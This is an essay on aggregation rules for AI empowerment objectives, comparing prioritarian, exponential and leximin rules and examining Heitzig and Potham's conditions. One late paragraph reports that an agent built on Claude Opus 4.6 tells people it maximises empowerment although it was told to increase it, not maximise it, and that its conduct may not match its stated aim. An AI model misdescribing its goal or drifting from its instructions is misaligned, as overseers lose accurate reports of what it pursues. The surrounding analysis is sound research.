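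The rule's origin in bargaining raises a related doubt. Nash wanted to know what rational bargainers would agree to, and bargainers count only what they gain over having no deal. Suppose Ana has 1 bit, nine others have 10 bits each, adding a bit takes 1 unit of resources for anyone, and the AI has 10 units. If zero means "no help from the AI", maximizing the product gives each person one more bit, so Ana has 2 and the others have 11. If zero means having no choice at all, which is closer to Nakamura and Kaneko's origin, the AI first uses 9 units to bring Ana up to 10 bits, then divides the last unit equally, so everyone has 10.1. A rule for meeting need should take into account that Ana started with less, which the bargaining version fails to do.

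The free choice of units also makes more sense in a negotiation than in a public service. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) distinguishes cases where a solution should reflect people's bargaining power from cases where a welfare function is given in advance. In the second kind of case, the condition that units don't matter is open to question. An AI that measures everyone's power in bits already has a unit with a fixed meaning. If one bit means the same for everybody, then a person who gets very few bits from an equal share of resources will be badly off, and maximizing the product divides the budget without taking this into account.

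## Prioritarian rules that give the less powerful extra weight

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Multiplying people's bits already has this effect, but it fixes the amount of extra weight, so a designer can't make Ana's second bit in the exchange example count for more than about 7.3 of the others' gains. Other prioritarian rules let the designer choose the amount.

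### Priority without equality

The philosopher Derek Parfit brought the view to prominence in a 1991 lecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) recounts his discussion of a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent can move to the city, where their sick child can get treatment, or to a suburb that suits their healthy child better. In Parfit's numbers, the city leaves the healthy child at 20 and the sick child at 10, while the suburb leaves them at 25 and 9, which is a larger total. Nagel called moving to the city an egalitarian decision, but Parfit saw another reason for it, that the sick child's gain may matter more simply because that child is badly off.

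Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Likewise, a prioritarian gives Ana's second bit extra weight because she has only one, and would give it the same weight if everyone else also had only one.

Prioritarianism differs from egalitarianism in how it evaluates changes where some people lose and nobody gains. Suppose a failure cuts everyone in the exchange example to 1 bit. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must call this an improvement in one respect, which many people find absurd. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Prioritarians avoid it because they add up an increasing function of each person's empowerment, so losses without gains lower the sum and nothing offsets them. Some egalitarians answer that levelling down is still worse overall, because the losses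 outweigh the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory must also be plausible about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

Taking power away from someone is not always levelling down. If Carla loses the ability to lock Ben's door, Ben can do more than before, and a prioritarian AI would count his gain.

Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the levelling down objection depends on a principle he calls the Slogan: one outcome cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He gives two counterexamples. In the first, a generation uses up natural resources and has children at once, when it could have saved resources and had children later. The later children would have been different people with better lives. The early children have lives worth living and would not otherwise exist, so the wasteful policy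 is worse for nobody, yet most people think it is worse. In the second, sinners fare better than saints in the afterlife, which harms no one but seems unjust.

Temkin adds an argument from Ingmar Persson that prioritarians violate the spirit of the Slogan too. Prioritarians hold that a benefit to a worse-off person improves the outcome more than an equal benefit to a better-off person, even though neither person benefits more. Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some are. He doesn't think anyone should be blinded, because equality is only one of the things that matter.

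His counterexamples are strong evidence against the Slogan, but a prioritarian can reject it and still see nothing good in levelling down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares four people at levels 3, 7, 10 and 15 with the same people at 1, 1, 5 and 5. The gaps are smaller in the second, but the two worst-off people have lost most of what they had.

The encyclopedia cites a theorem that any prioritarian ranking is also a ranking by the total minus some measure of inequality, so a prioritarian and an egalitarian could program an AI with the same formula for different reasons. The two views lead to different choices only if the egalitarian rejects separability. Temkin does so with a case in which space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet. The planet's inhabitants are equally well off in both versions of the case, but he thinks the travellers should sacrifice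 more to help them if everyone else in the universe is better off than they are than if everyone else is worse off. A prioritarian AI would give the inhabitants' gain the same weight in both versions.

Adler (2016), in *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, argues for priority to the worse off from the premise that a person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. If an outcome would raise Ben's well-being from 2 to 3 but lower Carla's from 6 to 5, they have opposing claims, each with one unit at stake. If people's levels of well-being affect the strength of their claims at all, Ben's claim is stronger. A utilitarian will deny that levels have this effect, so the argument is mainly useful to people who already suspect that they do.

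### Two families of weights

Many functions are concave, and economists mostly use two families of them. The first is the power family, which they name after Anthony Atkinson. It adds up

f(I) = I^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

over everyone, where I is a person's bits and ε, the inequality aversion, is zero or more. At ε = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and log I takes its place. The weight on a very small gain is 1/I^ε, so at ε = 2 it is a quarter as large for a person with twice as many bits.

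Setting ε = 0 gives the plain sum, and ε = 1 gives the product of bits. At ε = 2, f(I) is −1/I. Ana's second bit raises her term from −1 to −1/2, a gain of 1/2. An eleventh bit raises another person's term from −1/10 to −1/11, a gain of 1/110. Ana's second bit therefore counts 55 times as much as another person's eleventh.

| ε | Eleventh bits that equal Ana's second bit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 |
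| 1 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 3 | 432 |
| 5 | 29,575 |

As ε increases, the relative weight on the worse-off person grows without limit, and the rule approaches leximin, which gives the worst-off person absolute priority. With Parfit's numbers for the two children, the product favours the suburb by 225 to 200, and the rule favours the city only when ε is above about 1.9, which is already fairly high.

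The second family bears the names of Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, whose papers of 1976 and 1971 *Inequality and welfare* cites for it. It adds up

f(I) = −e^(−αI)

where a larger α means more priority for people with less. Each further bit a person has reduces the weight on their gains by the same factor, so the trade-off between two people depends only on the gap between them. In the exchange example the gap is nine bits, and Ana's gain counts as much as e^(9α) of the others' gains. Heitzig and Potham's exponential rule belongs to this family.

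If α is about 0.445, Ana's bit also counts as much as 55 of the others' bits under the exponential rule. The two rules then give the same result in the original example but very different results when everyone's power changes.

| Situation | Power family, ε = 2 | Exponential family, α = 0.445 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes from 1 to 2 bits, others from 10 to 11 | 55 | 55 |
| Everyone has 10 bits more: Ana goes from 11 to 12, others from 20 to 21 | 3.2 | 55 |
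| All amounts double: Ana goes from 2 to 4, others from 20 to 22 | 55 | 3,025 |

Trade-offs stay the same in the power family when everyone's bits double, and in the exponential family when everyone gains the same number of bits. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* reports that most researchers seem to prefer inequality measures that stay the same when all incomes change by the same proportion. This is a reason to use the power family for money, but it applies poorly to bits, because doubling everyone's bits squares their effective options. Ana goes from 2 options to 4, while a person with 10 bits goes from 1,024 to about a million. Adding one bit to everyone doubles everyone's options, which is much closer to an equal proportional change in income.

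The two families are the same family in different units. A person with I bits has N = 2^I options, so −2^(−ξI) equals −1/N^ξ, and an exponential rule for bits is a power rule for options with ε = 1 + ξ. Someone may still prefer the power family for bits because they care less about gaps between people who all have plenty. If Ana has 11 bits, or 2,048 options, her next bit may no longer seem worth 55 of anyone else's.

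Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, suggest another way to choose between rules. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal amounts, and Ben could gain without limit if Ana gave something up. The test is how much Ana could lose before the change stopped being an improvement. With 10 bits each and ε = 2, each person contributes −1/10, for a total of −0.2. Ben's term can never rise above zero, however much he gains, so Ana's can't fall below −0.2 without making the total worse. She therefore keeps at least 5 bits.

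Ana always keeps half of her amount at ε = 2 and about 70% at ε = 3, but she can lose nearly everything if ε is 1 or less. The product of bits therefore allows one person to be reduced to almost no power if someone else gains enough. Fleurbaey and Zambrano find this hard to defend and conclude that ε should be above 1.

Under an exponential rule, the largest acceptable loss is the same number of bits at every level. With α = 0.445 it is about 1.6 bits, so Ana would keep at least 8.4 of her 10 bits. But if she and Ben had only 1 bit each, she could lose all of hers. Fleurbaey and Zambrano think this may be a serious disadvantage of the exponential family, although a larger α shrinks the unprotected range.

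### From welfare to power

Philosophers usually apply priority to well-being over a whole life, and the argument changes when an AI distributes power. Adler grants that there is a plausible case for distributing resources or capabilities fairly, but holds that among the usual candidates only well-being has value in itself. If so, power, measured here in bits, matters only through its effect on someone's life. A person on a silent retreat may have few options and be content, while a rich person in chronic pain has many options. An AI that gives priority to people with fewer bits of power would favour the person on retreat. If it looks only a few hours ahead, it would also treat a healthy patient under anaesthetic as one of the least powerful people in the world.

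One reply is that the first bits usually improve a person's life the most. Someone with a single option can't leave a bad employer or refuse a treatment, and a second option may let them. Many of the options an eleventh bit adds will resemble those the person already had. But this is a claim about how much power benefits people, so a utilitarian could accept it too. It is also sometimes false, since someone's first bit may be a choice between two identical meals and their eleventh may let them get the one thing they always wanted.

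The other reply is that people should have some control over their lives whether or not it makes them happier. On this view, the first bit of empowerment is special because a person without it has no choice at all. That is a good reason to give the first bit a large weight, but a weak reason to value a sixth bit more than a seventh, as every concave rule does.

Another objection is that prioritarianism is just utilitarianism with different numbers, because one could redefine each person's well-being as f of the old amount and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers, much as Sen did about rescaling utility, that the measure of well-being must be plausible independently of the moral rule. Bits and effective options both meet that condition. Since bits are the logarithm of the number of effective options, a designer who counts options can call the plain sum of bits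 prioritarian.

Applying priority to uncertain outcomes raises a further problem, which Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve illustrate with a patient called Anandi. Translated into bits, one treatment gives her an equal chance of 4 or 7 bits, and another gives her an equal chance of 2 or 10. The second gives her more on average, 6 bits against 5.5. But if the AI takes the square root of each possible amount before averaging, which corresponds to ε = 0.5, the first treatment scores higher, 2.32 against 2.29. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that such caution makes sense when one person's gain is another's loss, but here only Anandi's prospects are at stake. The AI could instead apply the square root to her expected bits. But with several people, it would sometimes choose a plan that its own rule ranks as worse in every possible outcome.

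### Calibration dilemmas

Nebel and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, argue that giving the worse off even mild priority when the stakes are small can require giving them extreme priority when the stakes are large. They write about well-being, but say the results hold for other goods, such as indices of capability.

Suppose two people have the same number of bits of empowerment, and an AI could take 0.9 bits from one and give the other 1 bit. The total would rise by only 0.1 bits, so declining seems reasonable. But if an AI with a concave summed rule declines this exchange however many bits the two start with, it must also decline to take 8 bits from one person, no matter how much the other would gain.

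To see why, let v be the value of the last bit that each of them has. The AI declines the exchange, so the next bit up must be worth less than the top 0.9 of the last one. Because the rule is concave, that part is worth at most 0.9v. The same reasoning applies at every level, so each bit is worth less than nine-tenths of the bit below it. All the bits a person could ever gain are then worth less than

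0.9v + 0.81v + 0.729v + … = 9v

Each bit is worth more than 1/0.9 times the bit above it, so the last 8 bits together are worth more than 11.9v, and no gain can make up for losing them.

A designer could deny that the AI should decline the small exchange at every level. With ε = 2, the AI declines it only when both people have fewer than 18 bits, so the argument doesn't apply in this form. But Nebel and Stefánsson show that declining only at lower levels doesn't always avoid the problem. If the loss is 0.75 and the AI declines at every level up to 100, it must prefer a world with everyone at 75 to one with half the people at 55 and half at 1.67 million.

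The argument has another version for rules that depend only on ratios, such as the power family. If an AI declines to impose a 0.5% loss on one person for a 1% gain to another who starts at the same level, it must also decline to impose a 2% loss, however large the gain. The first refusal is more extreme than it sounds, since within the power family it requires an ε of more than 96. At ε = 2, the AI accepts any loss below about 0.98% for the same gain. This version shows that intuitions about small percentages are a poor guide to ε, and it gives little reason to worry about values such as 2 or 3.

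Another reply is to accept the large refusals. Nebel and Stefánsson find this unstable, because someone who is comfortable with such extreme priority has little reason to stop short of leximin. The refusals look more attractive in light of Fleurbaey and Zambrano's question about the largest acceptable loss, since they protect a person from near-total sacrifice. They may also be easier to accept for power than for well-being, because others have reason to fear an unlimited gain in one person's power.

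One could also conclude that aversion to the small exchanges is a mistake, which brings the rule closer to the plain sum. Nebel and Stefánsson take their results as some indirect support for utilitarianism, but they would prefer to find a theory that avoids both extremes. Dropping separability has not yet produced such a theory. They examine rules that weight people by their rank, from worst off to best off. If such a rule declines the exchange of 0.9 for 1 between every two neighbours in the ranking, then in a population of 10,000 it must prefer equality to a change in which half the people lose 2 units and the other half gain more than 10^229.

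## Heitzig and Potham's objective and the protection of the last bit of choice

Heitzig and Potham designed their exponential rule for human power, whereas the plain sum, Nash welfare and the usual prioritarian weights come from work on utility, income or data rates. In a first version, Heitzig and Potham (2025) picked the exponential form as a natural choice and set ξ, which controls the priority for people with little power, to 1. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive the form from explicit conditions and leave ξ open. The rule is

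P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))

where I₁ is again the first person's power in bits. The AI tries to raise P, which means making the sum in brackets as small as possible. At ξ = 1, each person adds one divided by their number of effective options, so someone with 2 options adds a half and someone with 1,024 options adds about a thousandth. The sum works like a measure of disempowerment. People with little power dominate it, and people with a lot of power hardly affect it.

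### From goals to bits

The derivation begins with one person and one goal, where a goal is a set of situations, such as all those in which door C is open. The AI models how the world changes and how each person would act if they had a given goal, but it does not estimate which goal anyone has.

For each goal, the AI estimates the person's capability C, which is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. If the person has already attained it, C is 1. Otherwise, C is the average of its possible values one step later, multiplied by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99, C is about 0.90 for a goal the person is certain to attain in ten steps. Heitzig and Potham's conditions on C would allow other formulas, and they say they chose the simplest.

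A person's individual power combines these capabilities across all the goals they might have:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. Four buttons that each reliably open a different door still give a person 2 bits. Suppose instead that each button opens its own door only half of the time and the next one otherwise, so every C is 1/2. At ζ = 2, each of the four terms C^ζ is 1/4. They add up to 1, which gives the person 0 bits on Heitzig and Potham's measure, although their empowerment is 1 bit. Someone whose four buttons all open the same door gets the same score on Heitzig and Potham's measure.

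Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 mainly because of a symmetry. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits of power. If chance alone determines the outcome, ζ = 2 gives the person −log₂ k bits, so power can be negative. This is an argument from elegance, and other values are defensible. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow ζ = 1, and point out that a small ζ favours many moderate capabilities while a large ζ favours a few strong ones.

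Because the AI estimates C from a model of how people really behave, someone who often makes mistakes has less power than someone who doesn't, even when both have the same choices. Heitzig and Potham show that this limits how many options an AI should offer. In their model of error, a fairly careful person does best with about 19 options, which give them 2.4 bits, while a much more careless person does best with 2 options and has only 0.1 bits. At ξ = 1, the next bit for the careless person counts about five times as much. The AI's estimate of people's competence therefore affects whom it helps, and a wrong estimate would misdirect its help.

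### The conditions for combining people

Nine conditions lead from individual power to P.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| P0, individualism | Only the power of individuals counts | Extra credit for what a group can do together |
| P1, anonymity | It makes no difference who has which amount | A larger weight for a paying customer |
| P2, continuity and monotonicity | More power for anyone is an improvement, and tiny changes have tiny effects | Leximin |
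| P3, independence | People whom a choice does not affect have no bearing on it | Weights that depend on a person's rank |
| P4, disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged | Any total or average of bits |
| P5, delay invariance | Reducing everyone's capability for every goal by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged | The product of bits |
| P6, Pigou–Dalton | Moving bits from someone with more to someone with less is an improvement | The plain sum of bits |
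| P7, limited trade-off | Some losses are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up | The plain sum of bits |
| P8, additivity for one person | If there is only one person, P adds up across independent parts of their life | Other scales for the same ranking |

Heitzig and Potham's objective measures power person by person, so it gives little weight to power that people hold only as a group. A single vote rarely decides an election, so the right to vote adds almost nothing to any one person's power, although voters together can replace a government. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in which the AI would measure the power of every possible group and base P on those amounts. This would be hard to compute, because thirty people can form more than a billion groups.

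The disempowerment focus is the most unusual condition. A person with unlimited power adds nothing to the sum in brackets, but every other person adds something and so lowers P. At ξ = 1, one person with 1 bit has a P of 1, and two people with 1 bit each have a P of 0. If someone's term disappeared when they died, the death of a person with little power would count as an improvement. This doesn't happen in the model because the list of people is fixed, so a dead person stays in the sum with little or no power. But a fixed list leaves out people born later, and Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics when an AI works on a very large scale.

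### Why the rule has to be exponential

The first four conditions, P0 to P3, imply that the AI must rank outcomes by a sum of f(I) over everyone. Delay invariance then largely determines f. As the product-of-bits example showed, it requires the ranking of two plans to stay the same when everyone loses the same number of bits. At ζ = 2, for instance, a delay that halves every capability divides each term in a person's individual power by four, so everyone loses 2 bits.

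Now suppose one person's third bit is worth as much as the fourth bits of q other people. If everyone has one bit less, the same trade must still be neutral, so one person's second bit is worth as much as the third bits of q others. The argument works from any starting level, so each bit is worth q times as much as the next. There are only three possibilities:

- If q is less than 1, later bits are worth more than earlier ones. The sum of everyone's options is a rule of this kind, with q = 1/2.
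- If q is exactly 1, all bits are worth the same, and the rule is the plain sum of bits.
- If q is greater than 1, each bit is worth less than the one before, and the rule is the exponential rule with q = 2^ξ.

Pigou–Dalton requires earlier bits to be worth more than later ones, which leaves only the exponential rule. Limited trade-off leads to the same rule, because it requires the total value of everything a person could still gain to be finite. The same argument applies to tenths or hundredths of a bit, so it determines the whole shape of f except for the choice of ξ.

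The product of bits satisfies Pigou–Dalton but has no constant q. Under that rule, a second bit is worth 1.7 times as much as a third, while an eleventh is worth only 1.1 times as much as a twelfth.

A defender of the plain sum can accept delay invariance but must reject the disempowerment focus as well as Pigou–Dalton and limited trade-off, because the plain sum violates all three. Heitzig and Potham's proof implies that the disempowerment focus and delay invariance together rule out the plain sum and the sum of options, even without Pigou–Dalton. The disempowerment focus therefore includes some aversion to inequality, although it appears to concern only people with unlimited power. Someone who thinks that a powerful person's options are worth something has a reason to reject it.

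A defender of the product has to reject both delay invariance and the disempowerment focus. Delay invariance is vulnerable for a reason unrelated to the product. Heitzig and Potham (2026) also assume that, in every situation, a person has already attained at least one possible goal, even if it is only the goal of being in that situation. No delay can reduce their capability for that goal. Suppose a delay halves their capability for every other goal, which cuts each of those goals' contribution to the total to a quarter. Someone with 1,024 options then drops to 1 + 1,023/4, or about 257, and loses about 2 bits. Ana, who has 2 options, drops to 1 + 1/4 and loses only about 0.7 bits.

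Strictly speaking, no delay affects all goals alike. The idea that everyone loses the same number of bits is almost correct for people with many options but clearly wrong for people with few, whom the rule mainly exists to protect. The 2025 version can avoid this problem because it lets the designer restrict goals to final outcomes, which nobody has attained in advance.

### Protecting the last bit

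In the exchange example, Ana's second bit counts 2^(9ξ) times as much as somebody else's eleventh under the exponential rule. That is 512 times as much at ξ = 1 and 262,144 times at ξ = 2, compared with about 7.3 times under the product of bits. The difference in weight is much smaller between people who have similar numbers of options. At ξ = 1, the AI may take one option from a person with 100 if it gives two to somebody else with 100, or five to somebody with 200.

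In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to stop an AI from "taking away a person's last binary choice". Suppose Ben and Carla have 1 bit each. Each adds 1/2 to the sum of disempowerment, so the sum is 1. If Ben loses his bit, his term rises to 1. Carla's term stays above zero however much she gains, so the sum exceeds 1 and the change is always for the worse.

The 2026 paper extends this to k other people who also start with 1 bit. The sum then starts at (k + 1)/2^ξ, and if Ben loses his bit, it ends above 1 however much the others gain. When k is at most 2^ξ − 1, the sum starts at 1 or less, so the others' gains cannot make up for Ben's loss.

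| ξ | Number of others whose gains can never outweigh Ben's last bit | Eleventh bits that equal Ana's second bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 512 |
| 2 | 3 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 7 | 134 million |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10^27 |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | about 10^89 |

At ξ = 1, the protection fails with just two other people. The AI may take Ben's only choice if both of the others go from 2 options to 5. Protecting him against 8 billion others would require a ξ of about 33, and at that value the rule is extreme in almost every other comparison. A lower ξ is enough if the others already have many options, because further gains to them then reduce the sum only a little. If all 8 billion have 10 bits, ξ only needs to be about 3.3.

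Heitzig and Potham admit that their conditions may seem extreme, especially because they oppose inequality of power so strongly. They suggest justifying this by the idea of minimal individual rights, citing the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura. Applied to power, this would mean that everyone should keep some small area of choice that no benefit to others can override.

The rule fits this idea only loosely. Because of delay invariance, it protects every bit in the same way as the last one. At ξ = 1, no gain to another person with 10 bits can make up for reducing Ben from 10 bits to 9, even though he would still have 512 options. Someone who believes in a minimal right would presumably want the protection to end once a person has enough.

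Ben's bit is also not protected when the AI could take it to benefit someone who has less than he does. If he has 1 bit and Carla has none, the AI may take his bit whenever this leaves Carla with more than 1. Every anonymous rule that counts each gain as an improvement allows this, because swapping their positions would be neutral and anything Carla gets beyond 1 bit would be a gain. A right would normally prevent this.

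At ξ = 1, a person has limited protection even against gains to one equally powerful person. The AI may reduce Ben from 1 bit to 0.01 if Carla goes from 1 bit to a little over 7. Under the product of bits, Carla would have to reach more than 100 bits, so that rule protects Ben far better here than the exponential rule does. In Fleurbaey and Zambrano's test, the largest acceptable loss under the exponential rule is just under 1/ξ bits. At ξ = 2 that is just under half a bit, which is closer to what most people would mean by protecting someone's last choice.

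Heitzig and Potham have the AI choose between plans at random, with higher-scoring plans more likely, because their measure may miss something important about power and they don't want the AI always to choose the plan with the highest score. A parameter β controls how strongly the AI favours better plans, and the 2025 experiment used a final value of 5. Suppose Ben and Carla have 1 bit each, and the AI can either leave things as they are or take Ben's bit for no benefit. At ξ = 1 and β = 5, ignoring the effects of time, it would take the bit with a probability of about 12%.

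The problem becomes much worse with more people, because P depends on the logarithm of the whole sum. Eight billion people with 10 bits each add about 7.8 million to the sum at ξ = 1, and Ben's loss adds only half a unit. The AI would be almost as likely to take Ben's last choice as to leave it alone. β would have to be about 70 million to make the AI a hundred times as likely to leave that choice alone as to take it. A designer who wants both a soft choice and firm protection for individuals would have to increase β with the size of the population, or exclude certain plans outright.

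### Dividing resources between two people

Heitzig and Potham apply the rule to an AI that divides a fixed amount of resources between two people. Each person turns m units into f(m) bits. In the supplement to the 2025 paper, they prove that an equal split is best if each further unit adds no more bits than the one before. They reach the same result in a more detailed model of a world with many yes-or-no features, which people can use resources to decide.

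The result can fail if later units add more than earlier ones. In one of their examples, m units give a person m² bits, and the AI has one unit to divide between two people. At ξ = 1, an equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit, and the sum is 1.68. If one person gets the whole unit, they have 1 bit and the other has none, and the sum is 1.5. The lower sum is better, so the AI gives everything to one person. At ξ = 4 the equal split is better, with a sum of 1 compared with 1.06. Pigou–Dalton favours an equal division of bits when bits can move one for one, but it does not rule out concentrating resources when doing so produces many more bits in total.

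In all these cases, the two people turn resources into power equally well. Neither paper works out what happens when one person needs far more resources per bit than another. If each person needs a fixed but different amount per bit, the exponential rule generally equalizes neither resources nor power, so the result for two similar people is a poor guide to how an AI would treat someone with a severe disability.

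### Moments and lifetimes

P describes a single moment, so to compare plans, the AI must also combine the values of P over time and across possible futures. Heitzig and Potham use an exponential form for both, with a parameter η for aversion to fluctuations over time and ρ for aversion to uncertainty. Their conditions would also allow a plain discounted sum over time and a plain average over possible futures. They choose the exponential forms because they want the AI to reduce fluctuations and uncertainty.

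The order of these steps matters. Suppose Ben has 10 bits when he is awake and almost none when he is asleep, while Ana has 1 bit day and night. While Ben is asleep, an AI can give one of them an extra bit for an hour. If it combines people moment by moment, it will favor Ben because he has less power than Ana at that moment, even though few people would say that he is worse off than her.

Whether sleep reduces Ben's power this much depends on how steeply the AI discounts delay, since he can pursue most of his goals after he wakes up. If the discount rate is 1% an hour, eight hours of sleep reduces his power by only 0.2 bits. If it is 1% a minute, he loses nearly all of his 10 bits. A designer can reduce the problem by choosing a low discount rate, but goals that a person needs to pursue immediately will still count for very little while that person sleeps.

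An appendix to the 2026 paper describes an alternative that first combines each person's power over their lifetime and then combines the results across people. If lifetime power were a simple average and Ben slept eight hours a day, he would have 6.7 bits and Ana would have 1. At ξ = 1, the extra bit would then count about 51 times as much for Ana as for Ben.

The formula in the appendix, however, gives more weight than an average would to the moments when a person has the least power, so Ben's hours of sleep lower his lifetime power considerably. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1 and the AI discounts everybody's future alike, the two orders of aggregation give the same ranking, and the sleeping Ben still has priority over Ana. Combining each person's power over their lifetime first removes his priority only if η is small enough relative to ξ. With η = 0.1 and ξ = 10, for instance, Ana's extra bit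 counts about 19 times as much as Ben's.

Aggregating power moment by moment also ignores how long each person has little of it. Suppose that in one world Ben and Carla take turns, so that each has 1 bit half of the time and 10 bits the other half, while in another Ben always has 1 bit and Carla always has 10. At every moment in both worlds, one person has 1 bit and the other has 10, so by anonymity P is always the same and the AI has no reason to prefer taking turns. If power were first averaged over each person's lifetime, Ben and Carla would have 5.5 bits each when taking turns, and the exponential rule would rank that world clearly higher.

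Heitzig and Potham nevertheless combine people's power at each moment first, for reasons they call mostly pragmatic. A measure of present power can be used to compare generations, or to compare people with AI systems. It can also serve as a reward signal in standard learning methods, or as a limit on an AI that pursues some other aim. Economists also tend to combine people first when they study growth and climate policy, although Heitzig and Potham note that philosophers more often begin with lifetimes. These are good engineering reasons, but they don't show that a sleeping person deserves more help than Ana.

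### Before or after the coin lands

As with the product of bits, the AI's decision when chance is involved depends on whether it applies the rule to the bits each person can expect or to the bits they have in each outcome. Suppose an AI can give Ben and Carla 1 bit each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 4 bits and the other none. At ξ = 1, giving them 1 bit each makes the sum 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI applies the rule before the toss, each person can expect 2 bits and the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, which is lower, so the AI tosses the coin. If it applies the rule after the toss, the sum is 1/16 + 1 whichever way the coin lands. That is more than 1, so the AI gives each of them 1 bit.

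Heitzig and Potham's objective applies the rule to each possible future and then combines the results, so it favours giving each person 1 bit. This fits the purpose of protecting people from ending up with no choice. But applying the rule in this order also makes the AI indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Ben the 4 bits, as long as the coin lands at once. Either way, one person ends up with 4 bits and the other with none. Many people would consider the toss fairer, since it gives Carla a chance.

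In a forum profile, Heitzig expresses both concerns about utility, preferring that two people get equal amounts for certain and, separately, that they have equal expectations. The published objective captures the concern for equal results much better than the concern for equal chances. It takes some account of chances if Ben and Carla have to wait for the coin to land, because capability is itself a probability. While they wait, each has an even chance of attaining the goals that only the winner can attain, which amounts to a little over 2 bits each at ζ = 2, ignoring the discount for delay. The AI counts this period in favour of the toss. It seems odd, though, that a longer wait for the result should make a lottery fairer.

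### Tests with one person

In the only experiment in the two papers, Heitzig and Potham in 2025 trained a simulated robot in a small grid world with one person behind a locked door. The robot did not know that the person wanted to reach a particular square and tried only to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This supports the measure of individual power in a simple setting, but it does not test how the rule combines people. With only one person, the sum has a single term, so every increasing function f ranks the possible situations at a given moment in the same way.

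The 2026 paper announces a companion paper on estimating these quantities in larger settings and testing the approach. As of early December 2026, neither that paper nor any test of the exponential rule with several people appears to have been published. The November 2026 work by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, concerns the power of individuals.

Heitzig has also tried a less formal approach, giving an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 written instructions to increase human power. The agent explains this purpose well in its posts, but Heitzig is not convinced that it acts on it. The agent often tells people that it is trying to maximise human empowerment, although Heitzig expressly instructed it to increase empowerment and not to maximise it.

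A first real test of the exponential rule could be small. Yang and colleagues plan to release the code for their grid worlds, so other researchers could run the rule on the same layouts at several values of ξ.

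## Leximin and absolute priority for the least powerful

Under the rules described so far, enough gains to other people can outweigh one person's gain. Under the exponential rule at ξ = 1, for example, Ana's second bit counts as much as 512 of the others' eleventh bits, so 513 of those bits outweigh it. Leximin ranks outcomes by how much empowerment the worst-off person has and uses other people's empowerment only to break ties. In the exchange example, therefore, no number of gains to people with 10 bits can outweigh one more bit for Ana.

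### Breaking ties

Maximin, a simpler rule, ranks outcomes by the smallest amount alone. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, compares a situation where three people have 6, 6 and 2 with one where they have 55, 5 and 2. The smallest amount is 2 in both, so maximin ranks them equally. Leximin then compares the second-smallest amounts, 6 and 5, and ranks the first situation higher, even though its total is 14 and the second's is 62.

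To compare two situations, leximin sorts the individual amounts of empowerment in each from lowest to highest. It then ranks higher the situation with the larger amount at the first position where the two lists differ.

Maximin can ignore gains to people other than the least powerful. Suppose Ana has 0 bits and no treatment can help her. Every plan then has the same smallest amount, so a maximin AI has no reason to help anybody. A leximin AI breaks the tie by comparing the next smallest amount. It also always prefers a change in which someone gains and nobody loses, because each position in the sorted list either stays the same or rises, so the first position to change rises.

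### Rawls's difference principle

The philosopher John Rawls made priority for the worst off famous. In *A Theory of Justice*, he asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or goals. One of his answers was the difference principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, it requires inequalities of income, wealth and powers to make the least advantaged better off than any other economic system would.

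Harsanyi thought it irrational to consider only the worst that could happen. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagined someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or a very interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane has a tiny chance of crashing. Anyone who always avoids the worst possible outcome has to take the dull job.

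This is a good objection to maximin as a rule for gambling. But in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called that rule and his criterion for distributing goods "two very different things" and gave reasons for the criterion that don't depend on the rule.

*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) discusses a later defence by Rawls, which starts from an equal division of income and wealth and appeals to reciprocity. Suppose an equal division of power would give everyone 4 bits. The first plan gives Ana 5 bits and the others 10 each, and the second gives Ana 4.5 and the others 12 each. Both are better for everyone than equality. But if the AI chooses the second plan over the first, the others gain at Ana's expense even though they already have more than she does, and reciprocity rules this out.

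Rawls's principle supports leximin less than its reputation suggests. It applies to what he called primary goods, such as income, wealth and positions of office, and it compares social classes rather than individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* reports that he first identified the least advantaged with people on half the median income or with unskilled workers. He later assumed that their physical needs and psychological capacities were "within the normal range". He therefore did not have in mind someone so severely ill that helping them takes a lot of resources.

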